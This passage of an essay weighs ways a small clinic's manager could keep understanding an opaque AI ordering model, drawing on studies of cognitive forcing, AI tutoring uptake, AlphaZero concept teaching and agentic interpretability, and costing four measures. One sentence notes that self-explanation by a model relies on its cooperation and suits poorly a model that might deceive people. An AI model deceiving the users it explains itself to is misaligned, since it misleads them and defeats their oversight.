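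Newer studies with language models suggest that the type of question matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted mistakes. People asked about the plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people asked "what if" a step were different, and reported no more mental effort. Yet they did not do significantly better than people who were asked nothing, and a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants favoured asking nothing. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an assistant could easily add questions that please people without making them more careful.

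When people have time, letting them try first has better support. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints for somebody whose solution contained mistakes. About 45% of the hints students wrote alone missed every mistake, compared with 25% when they had AI help from the start and 12.5% when they wrote a hint first and revised it with AI.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents about a local decision and asked for a reasoned essay, which earned points for valid arguments. With ten minutes, people who had GPT-4o throughout averaged 3.5 points, and those who got it only for the last third of the time averaged 1.9. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. People who had it throughout averaged 4.7, and those who got it late averaged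 5.8. The reversal is unlikely to be chance, although the gap at 30 minutes was not significant on its own. People who had GPT-4o for the full 30 minutes also remembered less of the documents than people who had no AI.

The assistant should therefore not ask the clinic's manager to guess the glove order first when the supplier's deadline is ten minutes away, though asking her to guess on a quiet Friday might teach her something.

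### Teaching what an opaque tool has learned

These methods keep people thinking about the task but don't reveal what an opaque tool has discovered. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to pass on such discoveries from AlphaZero, a program that became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero searches ahead through possible continuations, and its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the numbers along the continuation AlphaZero chose with those along continuations it rejected, and treated each pattern that separated the two as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from example positions and if it seemed to add something not already found in human games. The concepts had no names, so the researchers taught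 them through examples.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four improved. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or luck, because there were so few players and each was compared only with their own earlier score. Grandmasters are also unusually good at seeing the point of a move that nobody has explained, so the result is weak evidence of how a beginner would do.

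The grandmasters learned about chess from AlphaZero without learning how it calculates. Similar learning could still be useful at the clinic. Suppose the learned model orders extra test kits ten days before each school term. An assistant could find this pattern by comparing the model's orders with those from the six-rule sheet, check it against past records, and suggest it as a new rule. The manager would know more about her stockroom, and ordering by the sheet would waste less.

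Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model could teach users about itself. It would do this through conversation, whereas traditional interpretability methods inspect a model's inner workings. The model would build up a picture of what the user knows and use it to help the user understand the model better, much as a good teacher asks a pupil to predict an answer and then works on whatever the pupil got wrong.

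Kim and colleagues accept that this may sacrifice completeness for interaction. They consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might deceive people, since it relies on the model's cooperation. It is also hard to evaluate, because each person's replies change what the model does next. The clinic's ordering model can't hold a conversation, so the assistant would have to experiment on it, for instance by removing ten appointments to see how the order changed. The manager would learn only what those experiments revealed.

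### Learning modes and whether people use them

AI companies already offer versions of their assistants that teach. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), ChatGPT's Study Mode gives hints and asks questions one step at a time, while Gemini's Guided Learning introduces ideas gradually and checks that the user has followed. Anthropic has a Learning Mode for Claude. *TeachLM* (2025) found all three rudimentary and prone to give away answers. However, its tests were informal, the paper promotes a different way to train AI tutors, and the companies have since replaced the models.

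The evidence is stronger for LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching and built into Guided Learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors checked every LearnLM message before students saw it, and approved the vast majority unedited. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report that students in these sessions did at least as well as students whose tutors worked without LearnLM. The platform opened the chat automatically when a student's answer revealed a misconception.

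Far less happens when students have to start the conversation. In their own trial, Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two grades whose struggling students would use Khan Academy, an online learning platform, in their daily remedial math sessions. These students also had Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches without giving answers. Students in the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons.

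The programme raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what Khan Academy achieves without AI. Although 96% of the students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest included requests for jokes, but most were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

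The tutor was free and one click away during lessons that students had to attend, so access was not the obstacle to using it. When Khan Academy made it open by default in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

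A manager with a business to run may be more motivated than these children, who found mathematics hard, but she also has more to do. If the assistant offers a button marked "explain this order", she will probably press it in the first week and seldom afterwards. Anyone who wants her to keep understanding the orders will have to set aside time for it.

### Four measures for the clinic

The clinic could keep the learned model and add one or more of four measures. None would let the manager follow the model's calculation, but each would preserve other knowledge she might want. The costs below use the earlier rate of 25 pounds an hour, and the course is invented.

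| Measure | Monthly cost | What it preserves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-page diagram of what feeds the model | £10 | A working model of the system around the learned model | Skill at ordering, and any ability to repair the model |
| One order a month worked out without the model | £25 | Skill at ordering, and some knowledge of the model's limits | How the model or its inputs work |
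| The six-rule sheet as a fallback | £50, or £125 if it supplies every fourth order | A full working model of the sheet, and the ability to repair it | Any understanding of the learned model |
| One person trained to test and retrain the model | £21 to £83 | Knowledge of limits, and the ability to repair the model | Everyone else's understanding |

The diagram takes the least effort, and the control panel experiments suggest that a rough picture of the connections can help a lot when something breaks. The manager could use it to see where to look if gloves vanished from the order, but not to work out that 400 boxes is too many.

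The monthly exercise would help with that. The manager would spend an hour working out one weekly order by eye and then compare it with the model's. She shouldn't normally send her own order to the supplier. If the clinic would waste 20% of its budget without an ordering system, as assumed earlier, sending her order once a month would waste an extra 375 pounds. Comparing the two orders would give her the practice and take only her time. She would also decide before seeing the advice, as in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs, but on one order a month instead of all of them.

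The sheet is the only one of the four that would let the clinic manage without its supplier, and the insurance calculation already favoured keeping it as a backup. But people stop maintaining things they don't use. If nobody changes the two-week threshold when deliveries become monthly, the clinic won't find out until it needs the sheet.

Training one person preserves the most knowledge of the model itself. Suppose a two-day course costs 600 pounds, plus 400 pounds for 16 hours of the manager's time. That comes to 83 pounds a month if she leaves after a year, or 21 if she stays for four. Several clinics could share one specialist more cheaply, but they would have to wait their turn if the same fault affected them all. A nurse who likes puzzles might get more from the course than the manager, since forcing people to think was most helpful to those who enjoy thinking.

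For most small clinics, the diagram and the monthly exercise seem the best place to start. Together they cost 35 of the 300 pounds the model saves each month. A clinic that worries about its supplier's prices should add the sheet. A trained person makes more sense for a group of clinics, or for a tool whose mistakes could hurt somebody.

No study described here tested a monthly exercise, so once a month may be too seldom, or more often than she needs. If the manager agrees, the assistant could hold back the model's order on the first quiet Friday of each month until she has entered her own, and let her skip a week or cancel the arrangement whenever she likes. It could also record how far her estimate was from what the clinic later used. If she was within 10 boxes of gloves in January but off by 40 in June, the clinic would learn that she needs more practice without having run out of gloves.
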